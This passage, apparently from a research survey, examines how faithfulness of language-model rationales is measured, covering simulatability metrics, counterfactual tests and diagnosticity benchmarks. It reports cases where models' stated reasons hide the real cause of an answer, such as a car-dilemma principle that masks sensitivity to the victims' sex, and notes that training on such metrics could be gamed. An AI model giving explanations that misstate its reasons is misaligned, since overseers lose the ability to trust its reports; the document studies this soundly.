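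In their results on the larger version of CoS-E, human rationales scored +19.1, but rationales from a model that both answered and explained scored −6.06. That model got 55.61% of the questions right, while a model trained only to answer got 61.75%. A simulator that only copied the explaining model's answers would have scored 55.61 − 61.75 = −6.14, close to the reported −6.06. The negative score could therefore come entirely from the model's wrong answers, which the rationales conveyed perfectly.

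They chose this variant because they wanted to measure rationales from models they had deliberately disrupted, which often gave no usable answer to predict. They were checking whether a model's answer and rationale are associated at all, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In one test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the answer survived noise that ruined the rationale, or the reverse, the two would probably come from separate processes. In practice, the answers and rationales got worse together. On the hamburger question, the model still gave the right answer and a relevant explanation at a noise variance of 15. At 20 it gave neither, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

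In the other test, they found the input words that most influenced the answer, masked them, and retrained the model. This damaged the rationales more than masking random words did. Masking the words that most influenced the rationale likewise damaged the answers. Both results are evidence that the model's explanations were connected to its answers, but a model could pass both tests and still misdescribe how it used the words.

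### Measuring new information

A rationale can also be empty without being false or misleading. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls a rationale vacuous if it only joins the question and answer into a statement. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. On ECQA, both LAS and RQ gave such rationales high scores.

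REV measures how much a rationale adds to a vacuous one. Chen and colleagues train two evaluator models to produce the answer. The first, $g'$, sees only the vacuous rationale $b$. The second, $g$, sees $b$ and the real rationale $r$. The score is the difference in the log probabilities they give to the answer being explained, written $a$ here because it may be the model's answer or the correct one:

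$$\text{REV} = \log g(a \mid r,b) - \log g'(a \mid b).$$

Suppose the first evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6. If a rationale about cold slowing decay raises that probability to 0.9, REV is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A rationale that leaves the probability at 0.6 scores zero, and one that lowers it to 0.3 scores −0.69.

On 230 ECQA questions, crowd workers judged whether each rationale justified the answer and how much information it added. REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as the workers. LAS and RQ reversed two of the sources, scoring rationales written before the answer higher than those written after it. Human rationales also had a higher average REV score in ECQA (0.79) than in CoS-E (0.24), which fits other researchers' findings on the quality of the two datasets.

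REV measures support for an answer and doesn't check whether the support is true. Chen and colleagues applied it to chain-of-thought reasoning from two large models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. The average scores were close, 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA only 59%. For each model, right and wrong answers had similar score distributions. The false dates in the Al Capone rationale could also score well, because they are new information that points to the answer.

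A more basic problem with the design is that a vacuous rationale also contains the answer, so a good evaluator should be able to read the answer from it. If $g'$ gives the answer a probability of 0.98, no rationale can score above ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02. This may partly explain why even human explanations average only 0.075 on e-SNLI, though Chen and colleagues attribute the low average to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B".

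*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the metrics on StrategyQA using rationales of deliberately varied quality. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the first version gives human-written facts, including that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The second adds "The answer is True". The third restates the question and answer as a sentence, and the fourth gives only the answer. A good metric should score the first two about equally and well above the other two.

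| Metric | Facts | Facts plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, perhaps because its evaluator can't always infer yes or no from a restatement.

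Jiang and colleagues' own metric, RORA, tries to make the evaluator ignore the leaked parts:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most count as leaks. A small model is useful here because it can pick up shortcuts but not reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same.
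3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

RORA's score is how much the rationale raises the evaluator's log probability for the correct answer. RORA ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters. RQ did too, despite its failure in the table, so a metric that fails on planted leaks may still be usable for comparing ordinary rationales. RORA shares RQ's other limitation because it also targets the correct answer rather than the model's answer.

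### FRAME's checks on the metrics

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, take almost the opposite view of leakage. They treat these metrics as measures of consistency between a rationale and the model's answer. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so they use it as a reference rationale and set three requirements:

- The reference rationale should score higher than any other.
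- Its score should stay about the same when its wording changes and drop when its meaning changes.
- Its score should not depend on how accurate the model is.

No metric that used pretrained simulators met all three. Pretraining gives a simulator general knowledge, so it can often work out the correct answer without a rationale. The rationale can therefore improve its prediction of the model's answer much more when the model is wrong than when it is right. With a metric much like the one behind LAS, the reference rationale's score on e-SNLI differed by 33 points between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong.

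Chan and colleagues therefore propose simulators that start from random weights and learn only from the model's answers. This cut the difference to 2 points and raised the reference rationale's overall score from 9 to 55. The increase is partly automatic, since a simulator that predicts worse without the rationale has more room to improve with it. On CoS-E, the new simulators were much less sensitive to changes in meaning than pretrained ones that had learned from the correct answers.

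They tried the same idea on five people, using 50 CoS-E questions. To stop participants from using their knowledge of English, they shifted every letter one place forward in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The reference rationale raised accuracy by 72 points in code and by 52 in plain English. But people who can't read a question can still match a coded answer in the rationale to the same string among the options. The experiment shows that they can detect a restated answer, but it is hard to see how they could recognize that a good time is a reason to answer "have fun".

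A metric can't both meet FRAME's first requirement and penalize empty restatements, as REV and RORA are meant to do. The requirement makes sense for measuring consistency, but most people who ask for a rationale already have the answer. Chan and colleagues more or less concede this in their conclusion, where they say researchers should move beyond this kind of metric because the reference rationale gets the best score while revealing very little about anyone's reasoning.

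### Prompted models as simulators

LAS remained in use after this. For example, *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applied it to explanations from prompted language models. But researchers now often prompt a general-purpose language model with instructions and examples to act as the simulator, without training it on the model's answers. This is much more convenient, but such a simulator has even more knowledge of the task than T5 had.

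Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested several of these simulators on text classification, such as identifying someone's occupation from a biography. They put explanations only on the learning examples, as Hase and Bansal had done in their forward test. They chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Items the model got right can contribute at most 0.5 to that score, so these simulators predicted the model's answer on at least 40% of the items it got wrong, without any information about the model.

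Explanations of any kind, including free-text rationales, changed the predictions little. Three of the four simulators showed small gains and the fourth got worse. Telling the simulator to imitate the model, rather than just to do the task, generally lowered its score. The gains were clearest on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators couldn't solve the task as easily on their own.

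One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean, but explanations can still leak that meaning. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, in effect revealing that "Class 0" meant "surgeon". It beat every real method in its family, although it contained nothing about how the model decides. They recommend always including such a dummy for comparison, and using more of the model's errors and harder tasks.

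Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so a stronger simulator might make better use of explanations. But it would also solve more of the tasks unaided, so explanations would add even less on questions that the model gets right.

### Faithfulness, plausibility or neither

Researchers disagree about what a high simulatability score means. Hase and colleagues introduced LAS to measure faithfulness, because similarity to human explanations measures plausibility instead. Chan and colleagues say the score partly reflects faithfulness when the simulator is a model that reasons much like the original, and partly reflects plausibility when the simulator is a person, provided that people reason alike. Poché and colleagues treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness, separate from faithfulness.

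The choice of simulator affects the score. When Hase and colleagues acted as the simulator, they were better than T5 at predicting human answers and worse at predicting a model's, with an average difference of about 13 points. But using a model as the simulator doesn't make the score a measure of faithfulness, because the simulator sees the same text a person would and has no access to how the original model reached its answer. Assuming that the two models reason alike also creates a problem. If they were identical, the simulator would predict every answer without a rationale, and no rationale could score above zero.

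A high simulatability score on the original question is weak evidence that a rationale is faithful, whether the simulator is a person or a model. A rationale that omits the role of a planted hint can still score well if it makes a clear case for the option the model chose. A text generator trained to justify any answer it is given can also produce rationales that score well.

A high score from human simulators shows that a rationale communicates which answer the model gave, but not that the rationale is plausible. A reader who finds it absurd that hamburgers with friends lead to indigestion will still predict from that rationale that the model answered "indigestion".

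A low score is somewhat more informative if the simulator couldn't already guess the answer. It suggests that the rationale argues for a different answer or that the simulator can't follow it. Arguing for a different answer would be a fault in a rationale that people are supposed to rely on. Being hard to follow might not be a fault, since an accurate description of a model's computation could be too technical for the simulator.

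The case for faithfulness is stronger when simulators use the rationale to predict something other than the answer it came with. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved model simulators' predictions of answers to related questions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which they take as evidence of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also use altered questions, with both people and models as simulators. A rationale that restates the original answer helps much less in these tests, because the model may answer the new question differently.

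## Simulatability on changed questions

A rationale that gives away its own answer makes that answer easy to predict, so researchers now often apply a counterfactual test like Hase and Bansal's to free-text rationales. The simulator sees the original question and the model's answer, and predicts the model's answer to a changed question, once without the rationale and once with it. If $x'$ is the changed question and $\hat{y}'$ the model's answer to it, the gain from the rationale is

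$$P(g(x,\hat{y},r,x')=\hat{y}') - P(g(x,\hat{y},x')=\hat{y}').$$

The simulator knows the original answer $\hat{y}$ both times, so label leakage no longer raises the score by itself.

Suppose the hamburger question is changed so that someone eats a hamburger alone at their desk. A rationale that only restates "have fun" doesn't help a reader predict whether the model's answer will change. The rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" ties the answer to the friends, so a reader would expect a different answer without them. If the model still answers "have fun", the rationale has misled the reader about what mattered. Insertion tests also change the question, but they don't measure whether anyone could predict the model's new answer from the rationale.

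### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) worked out this kind of test for the explanations that language models write. In its account, a person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and forms a mental model of how the system behaves. The person then uses this to infer the system's answers to new questions, or abstains when the explanation gives no basis for an inference. The paper wants explanations to be general, meaning that they also reveal how the model handles inputs the person hasn't seen, and precise, meaning that the person's inferences match what the model does. With $h(x')$ for the inference and $\bot$ for abstaining, precision is

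$$\text{precision} = P(h(x')=\hat{y}' \mid h(x') \neq \bot).$$

Generality and precision can conflict. Suppose a model answers that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance because people can read anything published in their lifetime. This explanation is very general because it covers any person and any book. But it is imprecise if the model then answers that an illiterate man could not have read a novel published in his lifetime. The explanation "He was an adult in the United States in the 1920s" covers fewer questions but may better predict the model's answers to them.

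Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, so later studies subtract the accuracy without the explanation, as in the formula above.

Even with subtraction, the test can measure shared knowledge of the world as much as the quality of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the 2023 paper. A model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A bill weighs about a gram, so a model that compares weights in the same way should answer yes. But to predict this, the simulator needs the weight that the model would use for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. A simulator with no information about a bill's weight would gain nothing from a perfectly accurate explanation.

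### Changes to StrategyQA questions

Hong and Roth tested whether the result depends on how the question changes. They collected chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, then changed each question in seven ways. Four were specified edits, such as replacing a word. For the other three, they asked a language model to write a follow-up question whose answer it could confidently guess. The simulators were GPT-4.1, the weaker GPT-3.5 and 28 student volunteers, who predicted only GPT-4's answers.

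The table gives results for GPT-4's explanations. People saw both kinds of explanation, while the last column covers chain-of-thought only.

| Change to the question | Example | People without explanation | People with explanation | GPT-4.1's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse an assumption | "If there were no king of France but a president instead, …" | 36% | 40% | +18.6 |
| Add facts | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, …" | 76% | 82% | +1.0 |
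| Replace a word | "a sports car" for "a car" | 76% | 80% | +15.1 |
| Change a quantity | "some birds" for "all birds" | 82% | 84% | +23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes a new question | | 56% | 54% | +20.5 |
| GPT-4 writes a new question | | 46% | 47% | +14.9 |
| Llama 3.3 writes a new question | | 58% | 58% | +18.0 |

Explanations made the model simulators much more accurate, by about the same amount whether they came before or after the answer. With GPT-4.1 as the simulator, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.9 points across the three explained models, and post-hoc explanations raised it by 15.6. GPT-3.5's average gains were about twice as large, at 30.2 and 31.5 points.

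The human results are much weaker. With explanations, people's overall accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The margin of error on each figure is roughly 3.6 points, so the gain could easily be noise. People also predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same question twice. Even so, their average confidence in their predictions rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

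Much of the gap between people and models comes from the scoring. People had to choose yes or no, but the model simulators could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong prediction. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-4.1 guessed 76.8% of the time without GPT-4's reasoning and was right in 86.0% of those cases, for an overall accuracy of 66.0%. With the reasoning, it guessed 91.9% of the time and was right in 88.1% of those cases, for an overall accuracy of 80.9%. If only how often it guessed had changed, overall accuracy would have been 0.919 × 0.860, or 79.0%. So about 13 of the 15 points gained came from guessing more often. The 2 points that came from guessing more accurately are close to the human result.

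This also explains why explanations added almost nothing on questions with added facts. GPT-4.1 already guessed on 96% of those questions, so explanations could turn few refusals into guesses. The differences between the other kinds of change deserve little weight, because some of the published figures can't be right. For example, for word replacements with post-hoc explanations from GPT-4, the study reports that GPT-4.1 guessed on 52.8% of questions but got 56.1% of all questions right.

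The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations seemed to help when they contained a criterion that the answer to the new question also depended on. One explanation mentioned a program that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer to whether few American students are guaranteed lunch at school.

Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they hadn't singled out. In one case, the model answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, explaining that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight and would get damaged. The new question supposes that the Oscars have been modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes some of the model's reasons and leaves others, and the explanation doesn't show which would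 have been enough on their own. Many rationales list considerations without showing how much each one counts.

An explanation could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and naturally inferred that the model would answer that police work is dangerous, but the model answered differently.

### Other questions about the same passage

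Chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations no longer performed alike in Hong and Roth's next study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). The study used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, used the model's answer to one question to predict its answer to the other. In one pair, one question asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, and the other asks what type of group it is. The passage gives only 2014, so the correct response to the first question is to abstain. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

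Chain-of-thought raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 8B, 18.4 for Mistral 7B and 22.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3.2, 2.8 and 4.5 points. The gap remained when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the simulator for Llama, with gains of 17.9 points from chain-of-thought and 1.6 from post-hoc explanations.

The simulator prompts that Hong and Roth published contain the two questions and the model's answer but not the passage. A rationale that quotes the passage therefore gives the simulator facts it needs for the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the model. Showing the simulator one random sentence from the passage raised its accuracy at predicting Llama's answers by 4.5 points, more than Llama's own post-hoc explanations did.

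In one of their successful cases, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The simulator first predicted 1890, but after reading the model's reasoning, it correctly predicted that the model would abstain. But according to that reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, not an Eastern one, which practically answers the second question. An answer can therefore still leak when the two questions overlap.

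Hong and Roth also tested whether the gains transfer, by having the simulator predict one model's answers using another model's reasoning. If the gains came from information about a particular model in its reasoning, they should mostly disappear in this test. The table gives the gains in points.

| Model whose answers the simulator predicts | With its own reasoning | With another model's reasoning |
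|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

The average gain was 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, so about nine-tenths of the gain didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

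Another of their experiments always included the passage. They trained a small student model to imitate another model's answers, with or without also training it on that model's explanations. Training on Llama's chain-of-thought raised the student's agreement with Llama's answers by 15.3 points, compared with 0.5 for post-hoc explanations. For Mistral, post-hoc explanations did slightly better, with a gain of 4.3 points against 3.3 for chain-of-thought. The missing passage therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of chain-of-thought in the main experiment, but that advantage isn't consistent across models.

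### Patients, employees and moral dilemmas

Mayne and colleagues designed their test to avoid changes that are trivial, incoherent or dependent on outside knowledge. They took real records from six tabular datasets and wrote each one as a question. One question is whether a man in his forties with a certain type of chest pain, normal cholesterol and other listed details has heart disease. Others are about whether an employee will soon leave a company or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For the changed question, they picked another real record that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset, which they handled separately, consists of moral dilemmas in which a car must either continue or swerve. They used 7,000 pairs of questions in all.

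Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Five models acted as simulators. They predicted 72.50% of GPT-5.2's answers correctly without its explanations and 82.05% with them. NSG is therefore (0.8205 − 0.7250)/(1 − 0.7250) ≈ 34.7%, which means the explanations reduced the simulators' total errors by about a third.

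All 18 models tested had positive scores, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but this pattern didn't hold among proprietary models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 28.4%, below the 33.8% of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. A perfect score was impossible because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. A simulator that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%.

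Mean NSG varied a lot between datasets. It was 42.8% for diabetes prediction but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so its explanations made predictions clearly worse.

#### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a simulator more than any sensible explanation would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, which had given the same answer but had no access to how the original model reached it. NSG fell in all five model families, with drops ranging from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

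In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed record, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five simulators correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, but all five got it wrong when given Sonnet's.

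Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The advantage is statistically solid but small, since explanations from other models gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, very close to the share in the SQuAD transfer test.

The shared part of the benefit may still come from faithful explanations, since two models may both judge a patient by age and chest pain, and either one's explanation would then correctly describe the other. But an explanation could also help merely by making the original answer seem well founded, without naming the right reason. This could explain why, when a model's answer stayed the same on the changed record, simulators wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation but 12% to 20% with one. The difference between a model's own explanation and another model's is therefore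 the safest evidence of faithfulness here, although it probably understates how much the explanations reveal.

#### Explanations that misled every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and most of the stronger models were between 6% and 9%. The label is a little harsh, because it applies even if all five would have been wrong without the explanation.

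A model's explanation can mislead readers about how it will answer a changed question. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again, and would not have suspected that the victims' sex mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

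The researchers didn't find this pattern in general. In the income data, changing race, sex or age had no noticeable effect on whether explanations were misleading, but changing education or occupation did. They suggest that models mostly struggle to explain how they use important features, rather than systematically hiding bias.

### Unexpected behavior in real conversations

Tables are convenient because the possible reasons are few and clearly labeled. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for causes of model behavior in ordinary use, mostly in real conversations between people and chatbots. Their procedure has four steps:

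1. A model responds to each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags behavior that seems unexpected.
3. An automated investigator edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30 responses. The model had apparently inferred from the original names that the parameters were a maximum and a minimum, which is not how the function uses them.

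Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each of those edits promising enough to try.

They then asked Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3.5 397B to explain their own behavior, and gave the explanations to five simulators ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model's explanations improved on reading the conversation alone. (The paper's headline result, that none of the tools it tested helped, concerns tools that read a model's internal activity, so it is separate from this finding.)

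They suggest that the conflict with Mayne and colleagues may come from the difference in tasks. How they selected cases probably matters too. They looked for behavior that seemed odd, often mistakes, and a model that mixes up parameter names is unlikely to detect the error, since it could then have avoided it. Mayne and colleagues didn't select for surprising answers, and in most of their cases the model's decision probably followed from the features anyone would mention. Explanations could therefore help with typical decisions and fail on surprising ones. That would be a problem for oversight, because people most need explanations for surprising decisions.

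A model's written reasoning can also omit the cause of its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 3 8B that reasons before answering. They asked it to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who accepted the model's plausible reason would have predicted that the order of the list made no difference.

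### Training models to explain themselves predictably

Researchers can try to train models to write explanations that support predictions, as Hase and Potts (2026) did in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

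The difference makes sense because a planted hint is a single known influence that the model only has to learn when to report, while on an ordinary question it has to identify which of many features mattered. The 35-point gain is useful for anyone worried about that kind of hint, but it is weak evidence that the trained model explains itself better in general.

Karvonen and colleagues tried training on more varied material, with the investigators' findings as target answers. They used about 22,000 examples for the smaller Qwen model and 34,000 for the larger one. The trained models wrote detailed explanations that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. The models had learned to name specific edits that would supposedly change their behavior, but were often wrong. A strong simulator could usually predict better from the conversation alone, so trusting the explanation made it less accurate.

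Training the same models on a narrower task, predicting whether a given edit would change their behavior, worked better. Both improved considerably, including on conversations from a different source, and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which made its predictions by reading the conversation. So with this training, the models could learn to evaluate a proposed cause but not to identify one reliably.

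Karvonen and colleagues also used the yes-or-no task to test self-knowledge. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behavior and each other's, using the same data about each target. A model with privileged access to its own workings should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did. This is another reason to think any advantage from self-knowledge is slight. It doesn't contradict the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found, because a model might use self-knowledge when writing an explanation but not when answering a yes-or-no question. Karvonen and colleagues allow that an advantage might appear with more training data.

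Training on simulatability has another risk, because a model can make its explanations more predictive either by describing its behavior better or by changing its behavior to fit what it tends to write. If GPT-5.2 learned to follow its stated principle in the car dilemma, its explanation would become accurate, which might be welcome. But a model could also become more predictable by ignoring relevant details, which would raise its score while making its answers worse. Researchers who train on this measure should therefore check accuracy on the original task and compare the model's answers before and after training.

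### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the changed questions. For Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ between the two records. An explanation of one decision is mostly informative about similar cases. But when cases are very similar, guessing that the answer will stay the same often works, and Hong and Roth saw volunteers rely on this guess when a new question nearly repeated the old one. The most informative questions are probably close to the original but change something that could affect the answer. It would help if every study also reported the score of a simulator that always repeats the original answer.

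Gains also shrink as simulators get stronger. Among the five simulators that Mayne and colleagues used, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalization, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. A strong simulator can already infer much of what a typical explanation contains, so a large gain for a weak simulator may mean only that the explanation contains things a better-informed reader would already know.

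Results from model simulators don't transfer easily to people, either. On the StrategyQA questions that both judged, the model simulators' yes-or-no predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Both large positive results, on SQuAD and on the tables, come from model simulators alone. The only human evidence among these studies comes from the 28 volunteers, who gained 2 points.

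The type of task may matter most, and it could also explain the inconsistent results on chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought was about as useful as post-hoc explanation on StrategyQA and far more useful on SQuAD. It was less useful on the tables, where Mayne and colleagues got a higher NSG from the explanation addressed to the user than from the model's reasoning for every Qwen 3 model. The simulator lacked the passage on SQuAD, so it benefited from reasoning that cited the passage step by step. It already had all the facts on the tables, and an explanation was useful for identifying which features had decided the answer. The explanations for users averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, and a short list of deciding features is easier to apply to a new record than long reasoning.

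## Testing the faithfulness metrics on known cases

Faithfulness metrics often give conflicting results for the same rationale, and it is hard to tell which is right because nobody can observe a large model's true reasons for an answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the lack of ground truth. Researchers have tried to get round it by constructing rationales whose faithfulness they know in advance, checking whether the metrics rise together in training, and asking experts to label rationales.

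### Rationales with known faithfulness

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with a conflict between two metrics. Four methods scored how much each word of a movie review mattered to a classifier. LIME's scores ranked as the least faithful of the four under sufficiency, but as the most faithful under a metric that counts how many top-ranked words researchers must delete before the classification changes.

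To decide which metric to trust, they proposed measuring diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful rationale above an unfaithful one. This requires pairs in which one rationale is known to be more faithful, and they acknowledge the paradox that knowing this already requires a way to judge faithfulness. As a compromise, they used random importance scores as the unfaithful rationale in each pair and scores from methods like LIME as the faithful one, assuming that the latter are more faithful. If this assumption is at least 95% likely to hold for each pair, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than 0.05.

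Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best in their comparison. But *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 and 0.349, respectively, for normalized versions of the two, and 0.529 and 0.462 for softer versions that take each word's importance into account. Beating random numbers is also a weak test, since a metric could pass it and still fail to detect a convincing but false explanation.

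Random text can't stand in for an unfaithful rationale written in words. Zaman and Srivastava therefore change the facts that the model works from. Their measure, causal diagnosticity, works as follows:

1. They take a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and edit two copies of a model. One copy now treats Berlin as the capital of France, and the other treats London as the capital. Both should answer no.
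2. They write a rationale for each copy. Both rationales support the answer no, but one gives Berlin as the French capital and the other gives London.
3. They score both rationales on the Berlin copy. Only the Berlin rationale matches that copy's reason, so a good metric should give it the higher score.

Let $M_i$ be the edited model for question $i$, $r_i$ the matching rationale, $r_i'$ the mismatching one and $F$ the metric. With $n$ pairs,

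$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F_{M_i}(r_i) > F_{M_i}(r_i')\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Choosing between the rationales at random would give 0.5.

The Paris question is an example of fact-checking, and there are three other tasks. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", and the edits determine whether it can rely on Paris being a capital or only on Paris being a French city. In a counting question, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture. The multi-hop questions come from StrategyQA. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and the edits give Khan seven or eleven children instead of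 sixteen.

The table gives each metric's diagnosticity, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. The first three rows are for post-hoc rationales and the others are for chain-of-thought.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
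| Inserting a word | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

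Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no metric beats 0.50 on every task and model. Paraphrasing does score above 0.50 in all eight cases, but its lowest score is 0.509 and only five of the eight are significantly above chance. No metric in the table is significantly above chance on the multi-hop questions. With only 200 of these questions, a score had to be about 0.57 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. In follow-up experiments, CC-SHAP reached significance with a score of 0.575 on post-hoc rationales that Qwen had written itself, and paraphrasing did so with 0.615 on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

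#### Ties

The formula counts ties as failures, so a metric can score near zero without scoring the wrong rationale higher. The insertion test gives only a yes or no, and simulatability on a single question can take only a few values, so both produce many ties. For simulatability, a tie is the right result, since the Berlin and London rationales both indicate to the simulator that the model answered no.

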